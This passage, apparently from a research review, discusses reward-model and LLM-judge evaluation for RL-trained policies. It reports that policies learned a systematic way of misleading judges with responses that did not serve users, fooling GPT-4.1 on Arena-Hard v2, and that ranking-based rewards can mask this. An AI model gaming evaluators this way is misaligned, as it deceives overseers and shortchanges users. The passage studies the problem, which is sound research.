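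Wang, Mu and colleagues saw a similar difference. During training, they scored their policies with a separate scalar model trained on preferences from the same source as the test data. The scores began to fall early for the policies trained with the baseline reward models, but kept rising for the one trained with *GRAM-R2*.

Liu and colleagues then read their high-scoring policies' responses and found that the policies had learned a systematic way of misleading judges, with responses that did not serve the user. The method also worked on evaluators not used in training. On Arena-Hard v2's creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models. The team had already added instructions against such manipulation to the judging prompt.

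The reasoning judges' advantage therefore has two possible sources. They may have been harder to exploit, or they may have learned the gold standard's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that the gold standard also overrated the responses they overrated. Reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone, without access to the gold standard's reasoning, did not produce the same strong results, which supports the second explanation. Giving direct judges criteria written by the gold standard didn't produce those results either, while letting the reasoning judges reason for longer did improve the policies' ratings.

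This weakens any comparison that relies on automatic evaluators, including most of those in *RRC* and all four of MatrixReward's benchmarks. The best safeguard in *RRC* is its two tests with right answers, because an evaluator's preferences can't explain differences in their scores. With the 8-billion-parameter judges and a policy that reasons first, single-vote rankings beat the verdict probability by 3.7 to 4.0 points on MMLU-Redux and by 5.2 to 6.6 points on MATH-500. These tests cover knowledge and mathematics, but not the open-ended writing for which developers most need a judge.

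Ranking-based rewards do not obviously protect against over-optimisation. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairwise judges, the Llama policy again outscored much stronger models, this time on Arena-Hard v2's difficult general prompts as well as on creative writing. Counting wins within the group also makes the problem harder to notice, because the average reward stays constant whether the policy is improving or only learning to persuade the judge.
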